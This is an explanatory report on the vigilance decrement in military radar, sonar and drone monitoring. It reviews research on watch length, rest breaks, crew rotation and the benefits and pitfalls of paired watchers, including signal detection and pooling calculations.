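# Watch-length limits, crew rotation and paired monitoring in military surveillance, and whether they scale to one operator supervising many autonomous systems

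## How military watches are organized and why detection declines

Armed forces depend on people who watch radar, sonar and camera displays for signals that rarely appear. Psychologists call the ability to sustain this attention vigilance, and they have known since the 1940s that it declines with time on watch. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips from German submarines the longer they watched, even though they were extensively trained and had an obvious reason to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and his experiments confirmed the decline.

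The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections, or the slowing of responses, as a person keeps watching for rare signals. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review concerned with tank crews, the decline in many laboratory tasks is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

### What operators look for, and how seldom it comes

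A radar display shows echoes from ships, aircraft, waves and weather, and the operator has to pick out the ones that matter. According to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older course for junior officers, the surface search radar operator on a warship tracks and reports every surface contact, works out how close each will pass, and warns the weapon stations of low-flying aircraft. Contacts may appear every few minutes near a busy coast, but there may not be a hostile one during a whole deployment.

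Sonar operators monitor both sound and visual displays. Passive sonar picks up the noise a target makes, while active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo. In The War Zone's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See*, retired submarine sonarman Aaron Amick describes two main displays. The broadband display scrolls the total sound energy on each bearing down the screen. The narrowband display splits that energy into separate frequencies, which the operator must search bearing by bearing. In *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, a 2007 review from Canada's defence research agency, Arrabito, Abel and Lam noted that days or weeks can pass without a target. They also found no available data on how well sonar operators detect real targets.

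When a drone flies itself, its supervisor watches the sensor picture for people or vehicles of interest and the aircraft for signs that its automation has failed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this change from operating a machine to overseeing it a shift to supervisory control. The National Academies warned that the vigilance problem returns whenever an automated system malfunctions or something unusual happens. As aircraft become more reliable, failures become rarer, and the supervisor's job becomes more like the sonar operator's, with few signals to detect.

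Laboratory observers see signals much more often. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces three classic curves of declining detection, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. At sea, a week or more can pass before a single target appears, which is a reason for caution in applying laboratory results there.

### Two ways to miss more

Reporting a signal that is present is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a signal that is absent is a false alarm. Early researchers mostly counted hits, but hit counts alone can't show whether operators have become less able to detect signals or less willing to report them, a distinction that matters for any remedy.

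Signal detection theory, as Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, explains it, supposes that every event produces some amount of evidence in the observer's nervous system. Noise produces amounts that follow a bell curve. A signal in noise produces a second bell curve, shifted towards stronger evidence, and the two overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in units of their spread. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer demands before reporting. With *z* as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve,

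$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Suppose an operator sees 1,020 echoes in each half-hour, of which 20 come from real targets. In the first half-hour the operator reports 16 of the targets and also 50 of the 1,000 harmless echoes. In the second, hits drop to 12. Two quite different changes could produce that drop:

| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,000) | *d′* | Criterion (distance from centre of noise) |
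|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 16 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Second half-hour, stricter criterion | 12 | 13 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Second half-hour, lower sensitivity | 12 | 50 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

If false alarms fell to 13, the operator can still tell targets from clutter as well as before but has become more reluctant to report an echo. If false alarms stayed at 50, the operator has become worse at telling the two apart. An instruction to report doubtful echoes could recover the hits lost to reluctance, but it would also increase false alarms and would not restore lost sensitivity.

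Some choosiness is rational. Gawron gives the formula for the best criterion, here expressed as β, the ratio of the likelihood of the evidence under a signal to its likelihood under noise:

$$\beta_{\text{optimum}} = \frac{P(N)}{P(S)} \times \frac{V(CR) + C(FA)}{V(H) + C(M)}$$

*P(N)* and *P(S)* are the probabilities of noise and signal, *V* is the value of a correct rejection (*CR*) or a hit (*H*), and *C* is the cost of a false alarm (*FA*) or a miss (*M*). With 1,000 harmless echoes to 20 targets and equal stakes, β is 50. Even the stricter operator in the table has a β of only about 12. Rare signals therefore make a sensible observer less willing to report, and only a high cost for misses counteracts this. The U.S. Navy sets that cost through its instructions to lookouts, who search by eye. Its *Lookout Training Handbook* (2005) instructs them to report even the faintest hunch at night,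 because a doubtful report gets more people looking.

### Why detections fall

Psychologists have proposed many causes for the decrement. Three matter most for the design of watches, because each implies something different about the effect of a break or a second watcher.

The oldest explanation in common use is that a monotonous display lowers arousal, the body's general level of activation, and detection declines as a result. In support of this, Gawron reports that stimulants, loud sound and the threat of electric shock all improve performance on watch. If the theory is right, a break need not be restful, since any stimulating change should be enough. A second watcher would help mainly by providing company, though two people in the same dull room may both grow drowsy. The theory does not easily explain why newly trained operators' performance declines more than that of experienced operators,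 even though the new operators seem more aroused.

Depletion theorists hold nearly the opposite view, that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. Arrabito and colleagues favour this view, citing evidence that observers' ratings of mental demand climb steadily through a session and that blood flow to the brain falls along with performance. If they are right, a break has to give real rest from paying attention, and moving a tired operator to another demanding screen should achieve little. A second watcher would not restore the first one's attention, but one who started later would have attention that the first had already used up.

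An operator's criterion for reporting signals can shift without drowsiness or exhaustion. Trainees see many signals in a short time, expect the same on duty, and report less as they learn how few there are. Each weak signal they let pass further lowers their estimate of the signal rate, which makes them even stricter. Gawron calls this the vicious circle hypothesis. If this explains the decline, a break should help only if the operator comes back more willing to report. Adding a second watcher whose reports count equally should raise hits directly, because only one of the two has to report a signal, but the pair will also produce both people's false alarms.

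Recovery after a rest does not clearly distinguish between these accounts. By 1961 the psychologist Donald Broadbent suspected that the recovery was itself a change of criterion. *The vigilance decrement* describes how the statistical evidence has shifted back and forth since then. John Swets concluded in 1977 that studies consistently found a stricter criterion, but that a loss of sensitivity could not be assumed. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a drop in sensitivity in the great majority. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks yield so few false alarms that the number has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion can be mistaken for lost sensitivity. Other researchers have disputed that argument.

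Operators may miss some signals simply because they are looking elsewhere, daydreaming or briefly asleep. Such lapses reduce both hits and false alarms and are easy to mistake for a change in criterion or sensitivity. When Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues accounted for lapses in a large data set in 2022, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Of the possible causes, lapses offer the most hope that pairing will help, provided that the two people do not lapse at the same moment.

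The theory does not clearly predict whether sonar operators' sensitivity will decline. Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Arrabito and colleagues say that sonar listening requires comparison from memory, but that events usually come slowly.

### Minutes, hours and days

Psychologists use "watch" to mean a session at a screen, while sailors use it to mean a turn of duty. In this report, a spell is one unbroken period at a display, measured in minutes. A watch is a period of duty, usually several hours long, that may contain several spells. A watchbill is the schedule that assigns a crew's watches over days.

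Shorter spells address the effect of time on task, a decline in detection that begins within the first half-hour even in a rested person. The National Academies describe a simulation in which soldiers on three-hour sentry duty took longer to detect pop-up targets as time went on. The experimenters advised limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

Watch length affects fatigue, which builds up over hours of any kind of work. In another experiment in the same review, people worked three 12-hour days in a row, alternating one-hour vigilance tasks with data entry. Despite changing tasks, they reported growing more drowsy, strained and fatigued over each day and over the three days, although these mood ratings don't show whether they missed more signals.

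Only the watchbill can protect sleep and the body clock. In a simulated radar task, detections fell from 100 to 70 percent as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. Sleep loss impairs performance most in the early morning. Researchers often measure this impairment with the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), in which a person reacts as fast as possible to a simple stimulus for ten minutes or less. The PVT is highly sensitive to sleep loss, but it does not measure whether a person would notice a target such as a periscope.

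A watchbill can go wrong even when its individual watches look reasonable. The U.S. submarine force's old routine of six hours on and twelve off ran on an 18-hour cycle, so a sailor who started at midnight started next at 18:00, then at noon, then at 06:00. The CSL-CSP FON Newsletter's *Special Crew Rest Edition*, written for that force, criticized the schedule for ignoring the body clock. It noted that before the early 1960s submariners had stood four hours on and eight off, which fits a 24-hour day. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Get the Edge* gives a rule of thumb that the body needs about a day to adjust to each hour of shift change. The school's researchers favour shorter watches at fixed times, such as three hours on and nine off (3/9), even though these require more changes of watch.

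### Watch lengths and console rotation in practice

Military watches last much longer than the half-hour in which detection falls. Arrabito and colleagues give the usual sonar watch as 2–3 hours in helicopters, 4–8 hours in fixed-wing aircraft and 8–12 hours on vessels, with rest when operations allow. FAS's *Watch Rotation At Sea*, an undated note on U.S. Navy practice, lists four hours on and eight off as the normal pattern with three watch sections, and six on and six off with two. Amick writes in The War Zone that once a submarine reaches its patrol area, half of a 14-man sonar division is on duty at any time, eight hours on and eight off, and the search continues for up to six hours at a stretch.

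It is hard to tell from these figures how long anyone sits at one display without relief. The clearest rule on this comes from the U.S. Navy's *CIC Manual* (1945), which covers how to run a combat information center, the compartment where a ship gathers and plots what its sensors find. For battle stations on an amphibious command ship, the Navy considered it desirable to have two operators per radar, each alternating 30 minutes on the set with 30 minutes of rest. On ordinary watches, the operators were to rotate with the sailors who plotted contacts and manned the telephones. The half-hour rotation required many people. The command ship's battle bill lists eight operators and standbys for its three types of search radar, while attack transports had one operator for each radar and no standby.

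Later instructions are looser. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* leaves the watch supervisor to rotate people "as necessary" to limit boredom and fatigue, and gives no interval. No current public manual that sets one has been found, though restricted doctrine or a ship's own orders may well do so. Sailors could still rotate within a watch in principle, because the same sailors hold several skills. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) covers radar, communications and plotting in a single trade.

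### Limit, rotate, double

Armed forces thus have three defences against missed signals. They can limit the time a person spends at a display or on duty, rotate people at set intervals to rest or to another task, or add a second person to the watch. Each replacement requires a handover, in which the next operator takes over the display and learns the situation. In a civilian example from the Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *RFPNW Task 3.4.A*, a ship's lookout tells the relief which objects are in sight and already reported, what the recent weather has been, and what special instructions apply.

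Doubling covers several arrangements. In pooled monitoring, two or more people watch for the same signals, and a report by any of them counts for the team. In side-by-side monitoring, they keep each other company but experimenters score them separately. In a cross-check, one person verifies a colleague's or a machine's conclusion against the underlying data. Amick's sonar supervisor, who stands behind the operators looking for what they have missed, combines pooling with cross-checking. Doubling can be counterproductive because of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when a task is shared and nobody can tell who contributed what.

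All three defences were developed for crews with one or more people per sensor. In one-to-many control, a single operator supervises several or many uncrewed vehicles that act largely by themselves. Relieving that operator means handing over every vehicle at once, and adding a partner offsets some of the reduction in staff. It is also unclear how vigilance changes as the number of sources increases. The National Academies cite one study in which detection by observers of three displays declined from the first signal, and a series of studies with 6 to 36 sources in which detection declined little or not at all over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout.

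## Laboratory experiments on shorter spells and rest breaks

### The wartime radar watch

The RAF's Coastal Command, which hunted submarines from the air, needed to know how long an airborne radar operator should watch before someone else took over. In 1943 Mackworth and his fellow psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote a note for the command on the best length of watch for the ASV Mark III, a radar that found ships and surfaced submarines. Popular accounts say the RAF shortened its watches on their advice. The length they recommended is uncertain because the note was never published, but a record of Coastal Command's own limit survives.

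A member of an aviation history forum, k9kiwi, has posted a transcription of *Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41*, which Air Marshal J. C. Slessor signed on 12 June 1943. "When possible", an operator was to spend no more than 45 minutes at the radar indicator, then at least an hour on another duty before returning. Visual lookouts were to change every half-hour. If the transcription is accurate, the RAF adopted a limit in the same year as the note. But the order gives eye fatigue as its reason and does not mention Craik or Mackworth, so their influence is unproven.

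The rule was hard for a small crew to follow because it required three people who could work the radar. Coastal Command wanted a continuous radar watch day and night, and two operators taking turns would each have had only 45 minutes away from the set. The rule also depended on tired operators recovering while they did other work.

In the United States, I. H. Anderson reported in 1944 to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency for military science, on how the length and repetition of operating periods affected radar operators. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963), a report to the U.S. Air Force, describes experiments from 1944 by Lindsley and his associates, though it is unclear whether Anderson's report covers the same work. Air defence operators had failed to report targets that should have been obvious, and checks found no fault in the equipment.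 Lindsley's group had people watch simulated A-scopes, which show an echo as a spike along a line, and found that they missed more signals over long periods of watching. Adams mentions no recommended limit on watch length.

### Mackworth's Clock Test

Mackworth studied the problem with a task much simpler than watching a radar. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one equal step every second. Occasionally it made a double jump, moving two steps at once, which the participant had to report. Shalev puts the rate at 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while the usual description is 12 in each half-hour, so only one movement in 100 to 150 was a signal.

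Some participants watched for two hours without a break and some for one hour. Others watched for two half-hour periods separated by a half-hour rest. In the unbroken sessions, people missed many more double jumps after the first 30 minutes and kept missing them until the end. Three classic curves in *The vigilance decrement* show how large such a decline can be. Detection began at roughly 67, 72 and 85 percent, and within two hours it had fallen to a little above 50 percent in two of the laboratories and about 75 percent in the other.

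The half-hour's rest removed the decline, and participants detected as many double jumps in the second spell as in the first. The U.S. Navy's half-hour rotation of 1945 followed the same pattern, although it is not known whether the Navy took the idea from Mackworth. In Shalev's account the participants had only one break. Mackworth did not test whether a fifth or tenth break works as well as the first, which a radar crew alternating all night would need.

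He also found that people could recover without resting. In one two-hour condition, participants watched the pointer while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but after an hour a single call encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. An exhausted supply of attention therefore cannot have been the only problem. The call may have roused people who were drowsy, or made them more willing to report a jump they were unsure of.

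Mackworth gave another group a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and told them in advance to expect more signals then. The warning did not improve their performance. The comparison suggests that the interruption itself mattered, but the telephone message was also an encouragement, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

### Ten-minute breaks

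Alternating half an hour on watch with half an hour off takes two operators for each display. Research for the U.S. Army at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 1961 and 1962 produced a schedule that needs much less extra staffing. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees aged 18 to 26. An air defence research unit ran the experiments, but the trainees were not radar operators and saw only a short demonstration of the task before starting.

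Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a 13-inch-wide ring of 20 small red lamps. The lamps lit one after another for about a tenth of a second each, so that a single light seemed to hop around the ring 12 times a minute. A signal was a lamp that failed to light, which made the light seem to vanish for a moment or make an unusually long hop. Trainees responded by pressing a hand-held button. The experimenters told them that this was "a very simple and rather tedious job", and let them smoke and shift about as long as they kept their eyes on the display.

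At that speed a lamp was due to light 240 times a minute. In Experiment IV it failed to light 24 times an hour, or once in every 600 times it was due. Twenty trainees watched continuously for 90 minutes. Another twenty also watched for 90 minutes, but left the booth for ten minutes after the first half-hour and again after the second. The continuous group's detections dropped markedly and stayed low, while the rested group's stayed high and almost constant. Experiment V repeated the comparison with 40 more trainees and only six failures an hour, or one in every 2,400, and found the same pattern. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in both experiments (*p* < .01).

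The rested group's steady performance may slightly exaggerate the benefit of the breaks. The statistical test compared the groups' overall scores, so the claim that detection hardly fell comes from reading the graphs. Bergum and Lehr also noted that many people get perfect scores when conditions are good, and a small loss of alertness would not show in a perfect score. There were six signals an hour, so participants had only three to catch in each half-hour.

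Bergum and Lehr favoured motivation as the reason the breaks helped, partly because visits from a superior also kept performance up. Their experiment with money fits that view poorly. They offered trainees 20 cents for each signal detected and took away 20 cents for each one missed. Trainees lost nothing for false reports, so they could earn more by pressing the button whenever in doubt. The paid group did better than an unpaid group for the first 20 minutes but no better for the remaining 40. The money evidently could not keep people watching well for an hour. After a rest the payments stopped, and over the next 90 minutes the group that had been paid did worse than the group that had never been paid.

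Commanders could also tell operators when the watch will end, which is easier to arrange than a break. In Experiment XI, 20 trainees knew the session would last 135 minutes and could follow the time on watches or clocks. Another 20 gave up their watches and were not told how long the session would last. Between the fourth and last fifths of the session, detections rose by 18 percent in the informed group and did not change in the other.

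The late improvement only brought the informed group back level with the uninformed one, after it had fallen well behind in the middle of the session. Over the whole session the informed group tended to do slightly worse, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On a real watch, a target is as likely to appear in the middle as at the end, so telling operators when they will finish would be a poor substitute for relieving them.

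### How short a break can be

Bergum and Lehr thought that pauses shorter than ten minutes might work equally well, but did not test any. Two experimenters had already tested such pauses in 1958, and *The vigilance decrement* summarizes both studies.

Jenkins had people press a button when a light flashed while they watched a clock-like pointer for double steps. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the light as the session went on. Both declines were much smaller in another group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes.

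Jenkins also found that people detected fewer pointer signals and made more false reports when they were responding slowly to the light than when they were responding quickly, which suggests lower sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion.

McCormack measured only response speed. Responses slowed over a session of 40 to 50 minutes, and an interruption after 40 minutes made them faster again. A longer interruption helped more. Very short pauses may therefore restore only part of what has been lost, at least after a long spell. Jenkins's half-minute pauses came after just five minutes, before performance could decline much, which may be why they were enough.

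The length of a break matters to a crew mainly because somebody has to cover it. If operators take ten minutes off after every 30, four of them can keep three displays manned. The fourth relieves each of the others for ten minutes and then takes a break too, but has to change displays twice in half an hour. Jenkins's schedule would take people away for only about a tenth of the time, and a supervisor might be able to cover the breaks. But a relief who looks at an unfamiliar radar picture for 30 seconds may have little chance of noticing anything in it. Ten minutes is the shortest break that Bergum and Lehr's results directly support after a half-hour spell, and only for a display as simple as a ring of lamps.

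### Whether other work serves as rest

The RAF's order and the U.S. Navy's rotation of radar operators with plotters and telephone talkers both depended on other work giving some relief. Depletion theorists would doubt that it did if the work was demanding.

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested this with a task hard enough that performance declined within minutes. Students watched a screen on which a small black oval flashed every 1.2 seconds. They pressed a key if it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre and did nothing if it appeared 20 millimetres away. Eight of every 44 ovals were targets. After two blocks, the students spent 1.76 minutes on one of several activities, then resumed the task.

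The first experiment had 266 students in three groups. One group rested while messages showed the time left, another watched for the letter O among Ds and reversed Ds, and the third carried on with the ovals. Helton and Russell combined hits and false alarms into *A′*, a measure of sensitivity on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in the group that rested. It fell from 0.910 to 0.886 in the letter group, almost the same drop as in the group that carried on with the ovals. Changing to the letters did make responses slow less, by 33 milliseconds compared with 70 in the oval group.

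Helton and Russell's second experiment had 521 students and longer blocks, and it added two memory tasks. In one, students saw four letters and then judged whether another letter had been among them. The other task used the positions of dots instead of letters.

| Activity during the interruption | *A′* before | *A′* after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
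| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

Sensitivity improved after rest and declined without a change of task, and only these two changes were statistically reliable. The three other activities had intermediate effects and seemed to halt the decline, whereas rest reversed it.

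Helton and Russell saw this as support for a version of the depletion theory in which different kinds of work draw on separate supplies of attention. Remembering letters has least in common with judging where an oval is, so it should interfere least. They had predicted that rest would rank first, letter memory second, and continuous watching last, with the other two activities in either order between them. Only 2 of the 120 possible rankings fit that prediction, and the results matched one of them on both sensitivity and speed.

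The odds are less impressive than they sound, because almost anyone would expect rest to come first and uninterrupted work last. The three remaining activities can be ranked in six ways, and two of those fit the prediction, so it had a one in three chance of succeeding by luck. The same students also produced both rankings, so the second only weakly confirms the first. Helton and Russell acknowledged another possible explanation, that letter memory was simply the least tiring of the three tasks.

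The evidence that rest is better than the other tasks is much stronger than the evidence for how those tasks rank. Monotony alone does not easily explain the advantage of rest, since looking at a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory game. The results suggest that moving to another screen is a poor break for a radar operator. Talking on a telephone might be better, and plotting the positions of contacts might fall somewhere in between. These are guesses from activities that lasted less than two minutes, and an hour of lighter duty may be far more restful than any of them.

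Helton and Russell also argued that people need to know how long a break will last. Someone who may have to resume at any moment has to keep watching for the call, so the break becomes another vigilance task. An operator who rests beside the console, listening for a supervisor's order to return, may have this problem.

### How long recovery lasts

The experiments provide much stronger evidence that people recover than of how long the recovery lasts. Helton and Russell tested their students for less than two minutes after the interruption. Bergum and Lehr's trainees kept up their performance for half an hour after each break, but the published scores are averages for the whole half-hour, so they would not reveal a decline in the last ten minutes.

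Other experiments in the Fort Bliss series indicate that a break only restarts the decline from the beginning. In one, 60 trainees watched for an hour, rested for 20 minutes and then watched for another 90 minutes straight. Their detections fell significantly during those 90 minutes. The trainees in Experiment XI had also rested for 20 minutes after a practice session, but this did not protect them from a decline over the next 135 minutes. Rest before a long spell therefore does not replace breaks during it.

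Adams tested people on nine consecutive days and again a week later. They slowed down within each session, but the slowing did not grow from one day to the next. They presumably slept normally between sessions, which sailors on a rotating watchbill often do not.

The hours between these extremes are largely unexplored. A sonar operator who took ten minutes off after every 30 would complete 18 spells in a 12-hour watch. Bergum and Lehr gave participants at most four breaks, in a 150-minute session that also included either a second watcher or visits from a supervisor, and detection still declined slightly. Experiments of two or three hours cannot show whether breaks keep counteracting the general fatigue of a long night.

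### From lamps and pointers to real displays

A break can restore less performance when signals are easy to see, because performance declines less in the first place. In another experiment, Bergum and Lehr gave some trainees the ring of lamps and others a meter whose needle swung about 15 degrees at each signal, with the same signal timing for both groups. Trainees detected 94.9 percent of the signals on the meter and 82.2 percent on the lamps, and detection on the meter declined little over time.

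Adams took this argument further with an apparatus that imitated an air defence display, in which aircraft symbols drifted slowly across a 22-inch-wide screen. The signal was a letter G beside one of the aircraft changing to an F, which stayed for 20 seconds. In three-hour sessions, people detected virtually all the signals but took longer to respond as the session went on. Those who also had to make a simple decision about each aircraft slowed down less than those who only reported the change. Adams concluded that the vigilance decrement was probably "of little practical consequence for most systems" of this kind.

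That conclusion is reasonable for a display on which a computer has already turned echoes into symbols and each change stays visible until someone notices it. It does not apply to a faint radar echo that appears for a moment, or to a sonar trace that the operator must pick out of noise. Armed forces use both kinds of display, and the case for frequent breaks is much stronger for the second kind.

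The lack of data on false alarms is a more serious gap in the evidence. Bergum and Lehr's equipment recorded every button press, but they published only correct detections and response speed. The breaks may therefore have made the trainees more willing to report a signal without improving their sensitivity. On a warship, the same change would send more doubtful contacts to the people who have to act on them. Helton and Russell's results show a gain in sensitivity, but their sessions lasted about four to seven minutes and nearly a fifth of the events were targets. No test of break length from 2025 or 2026 has turned up that would close this gap, and recent debate has been more about how to measure the decline than how to prevent it.

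Even the rarest signals in these experiments came six times an hour, far more often than targets appear at sea. The participants also missed nothing by taking a break. When Bergum and Lehr's trainees left the booth, the session stopped, and when they returned, the lamps were going round as before. But a radar operator who comes back after ten minutes finds that the contacts have moved, new ones may have appeared, and someone else has been deciding which of them matter.

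## Whether two watchers detect more than one

Armed forces can assign two people to watch the same display throughout, so that one may see what the other misses. This takes one extra person for each display, whereas giving single operators the ten-minute breaks that Bergum and Lehr tested takes one extra person for every three displays. The second watcher therefore has to improve detection a good deal to justify the extra staff.

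### The pooling formula

The case for pooled monitoring starts from a short calculation. Suppose that each of *n* people detects a signal with probability *p*, and therefore misses it with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose also that their misses are independent, so that one person's miss makes another's neither more nor less likely. All of them then miss the signal with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team fails only when everyone does, so

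$$P(\text{team detects}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An operator who detects 70 percent of signals misses 30 percent. Two such operators would both miss only 9 percent of signals, so together they would detect 91 percent. Three would detect 97.3 percent. The second operator adds 21 percentage points and the third only about six.

Engineers use the same formula to calculate how much a backup part improves a machine. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) explains that if a component fails one time in ten, two independent ones fail together one time in a hundred. But two operators are less independent than two components, because each knows they have a partner and both are looking at the same picture, often at the same hour of the night.

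The formula also applies to false alarms. If each operator reports 5 percent of harmless echoes, and their mistakes are independent, the pair reports 9.75 percent. On a display with 20 targets and 1,000 harmless echoes in half an hour, a second watcher would raise hits from 14 to about 18 and false alarms from 50 to about 98, which is about 11 extra false alarms for each extra target detected.

### When both people miss the same signal

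Wiener (1963), in *On the probability of detection of a signal by multiple monitors*, warned that independence is probably an unjustified assumption, and that multiplying the probabilities gives a false idea of what additional monitors achieve. The size of the error depends on how often the two people miss the same signals. With *q* for the probability that one person misses, and *r* for the correlation between their misses,

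$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + r\,q(1 - q)$$

If *r* is 0, the two watchers miss signals independently, and the pair misses 9 percent of them. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same signals and the second person adds nothing. At *r* = 0.5 the pair misses 19.5 percent, so it detects 80.5 percent instead of 91 and loses half of the gain expected from independent watchers.

Partners who don't influence each other can still miss the same signals, because some signals are harder to see. Suppose half the signals are strong and each operator detects 95 percent of them, while the other half are faint and each detects 45 percent. Each operator still detects 70 percent overall. A pair would detect nearly all the strong signals and about 70 percent of the faint ones, or about 85 percent of the total. The second watcher adds least on the strong signals, because one operator already detects most of them.

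Evidence from forecasting suggests that shared difficulty can greatly increase how often people are wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on errors in teams, examined people who forecast events. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95 percent of questions, about 20 times the 0.15 percent expected if their errors were independent. Once the paper adjusted for question difficulty and each person's accuracy, members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together only 1.15 times as often as people from different teams. Shared training made no difference. Forecasting is very different from watching a radar, but these results suggest that hard questions caused most of the shared errors and that communication added a little.

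Two watchers can miss the same signal for other reasons too. If they start a spell together, their detection declines over the same period. They may also both be short of sleep on the same watchbill, or be talking to each other when a signal appears. Staggering their spells would address the shared decline, but it would not make faint signals easier to detect.

### Whether one report is enough

A crew also has to decide what counts as a report from the pair. The formula applies when either person can raise the alarm, but a crew could require the two to agree, which reduces both hits and false alarms. The table shows several rules for independent operators who each detect 70 percent of signals and report 5 percent of harmless echoes.

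| Rule | Signals detected | Harmless echoes reported |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 70% | 5% |
| Either of two | 91% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 49% | 0.25% |
| Any of three | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.01% |

Requiring two operators to agree would be a poor rule for rare targets, because the pair would miss half of them. If two out of three operators had to report a target, they would detect more targets and raise fewer false alarms than a single operator, but this would require three people.

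*Team Size and Decision Rule in the Performance of Simulated Monitoring Teams* tested such rules on real watchers' records, randomly combining individuals' responses into imaginary teams of two to five. Teams that needed only one member to respond had the most correct detections, and teams that needed every member to respond had no false alarms. The members never worked together, so the results show the effect of combining reports without any effect from working alongside someone. Researchers could find out whether real partners help or hinder each other by comparing a real pair with an imaginary one made from two people who watched alone.

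A single operator can also detect more signals by reporting more doubtful echoes. The operator in the table has a sensitivity, *d′*, of about 2.2. If that operator accepted false alarms on 9.75 percent of harmless echoes, as the independent pair does, hits would rise to about 81 percent. The independent pair detects 91 percent, so the second person adds information. But if the partners' misses have a correlation of 0.5 while their false alarms stay independent, the pair detects 80.5 percent, no more than the single operator would at the same false-alarm rate.

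That comparison somewhat understates the pair's advantage, because two people who miss the same signals probably also mistake the same clutter for signals. If their false alarms were as correlated as their misses, the pair would report only 7.4 percent of harmless echoes. A single operator with that false-alarm rate would detect about 76 percent of signals, about four percentage points fewer than the pair. An experiment that counts only hits cannot show whether a crew needed a second watcher or only different instructions for the first.

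Partners can get more out of their two views by telling each other how sure they are. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, analysed an ideal group that combines its members' observations, and found that its performance depends on the number of members, their individual sensitivities and the correlation between what they observe. For two equally good observers whose evidence has a correlation of *ρ*, the best possible sensitivity is

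$$d'_{\text{pair}} = d' \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + \rho}}$$

For the operator in the example, *d′* would rise from about 2.2 to 3.1 if the observations were independent, and to 2.5 if *ρ* were 0.5. These are upper limits. To reach them, the partners would have to discuss doubtful echoes and give each other's opinions the proper weight, and the discussion would take attention away from the display.

### Sagan's case against adding people

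The formula also assumes that people watch as well with a partner as they do alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this kind of assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at US nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to add more guards, but Sagan warned that adding them could make the sites less secure.

Sagan described three ways in which adding guards might make a site less secure. An extra guard might disable the whole force, for instance by secretly working for the attackers. Guards might make less effort because they expected their colleagues to do the work, which Sagan called social shirking and psychologists call social loafing. Managers might also take greater risks because they felt better protected. Similar problems could arise on watch. One partner might start a conversation that distracts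 both, each might leave the other to deal with a doubtful echo, and a captain with two watchers might keep them at the display for longer.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's example of shirking, in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn objected that subtracting a fixed amount reduces the total to zero at six guards. He proposed multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The table shows the results of both methods.

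| Number of people | Subtracting 15 points: each person | Subtracting 15 points: group | Multiplying by 0.85: each person | Multiplying by 0.85: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Two people do better than one in both versions, so Sagan's numbers give no reason to avoid pairs. Whether they give a reason to avoid large groups depends on how shirking grows as people are added. Sagan assumed the figure of 15 points, and Bunn noted that there were no public data on how strong the effect is.

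Paired operators may both slacken and tend to miss the same targets. Two operators who each detect 70 percent alone would detect 80.5 percent as a pair if the correlation between their misses were 0.5 and neither slackened. If their misses were independent but each operator's detection rate fell by 15 percentage points, they would detect just under 80 percent. With both problems, they would detect about 67 percent, slightly less than one of them would have detected alone.

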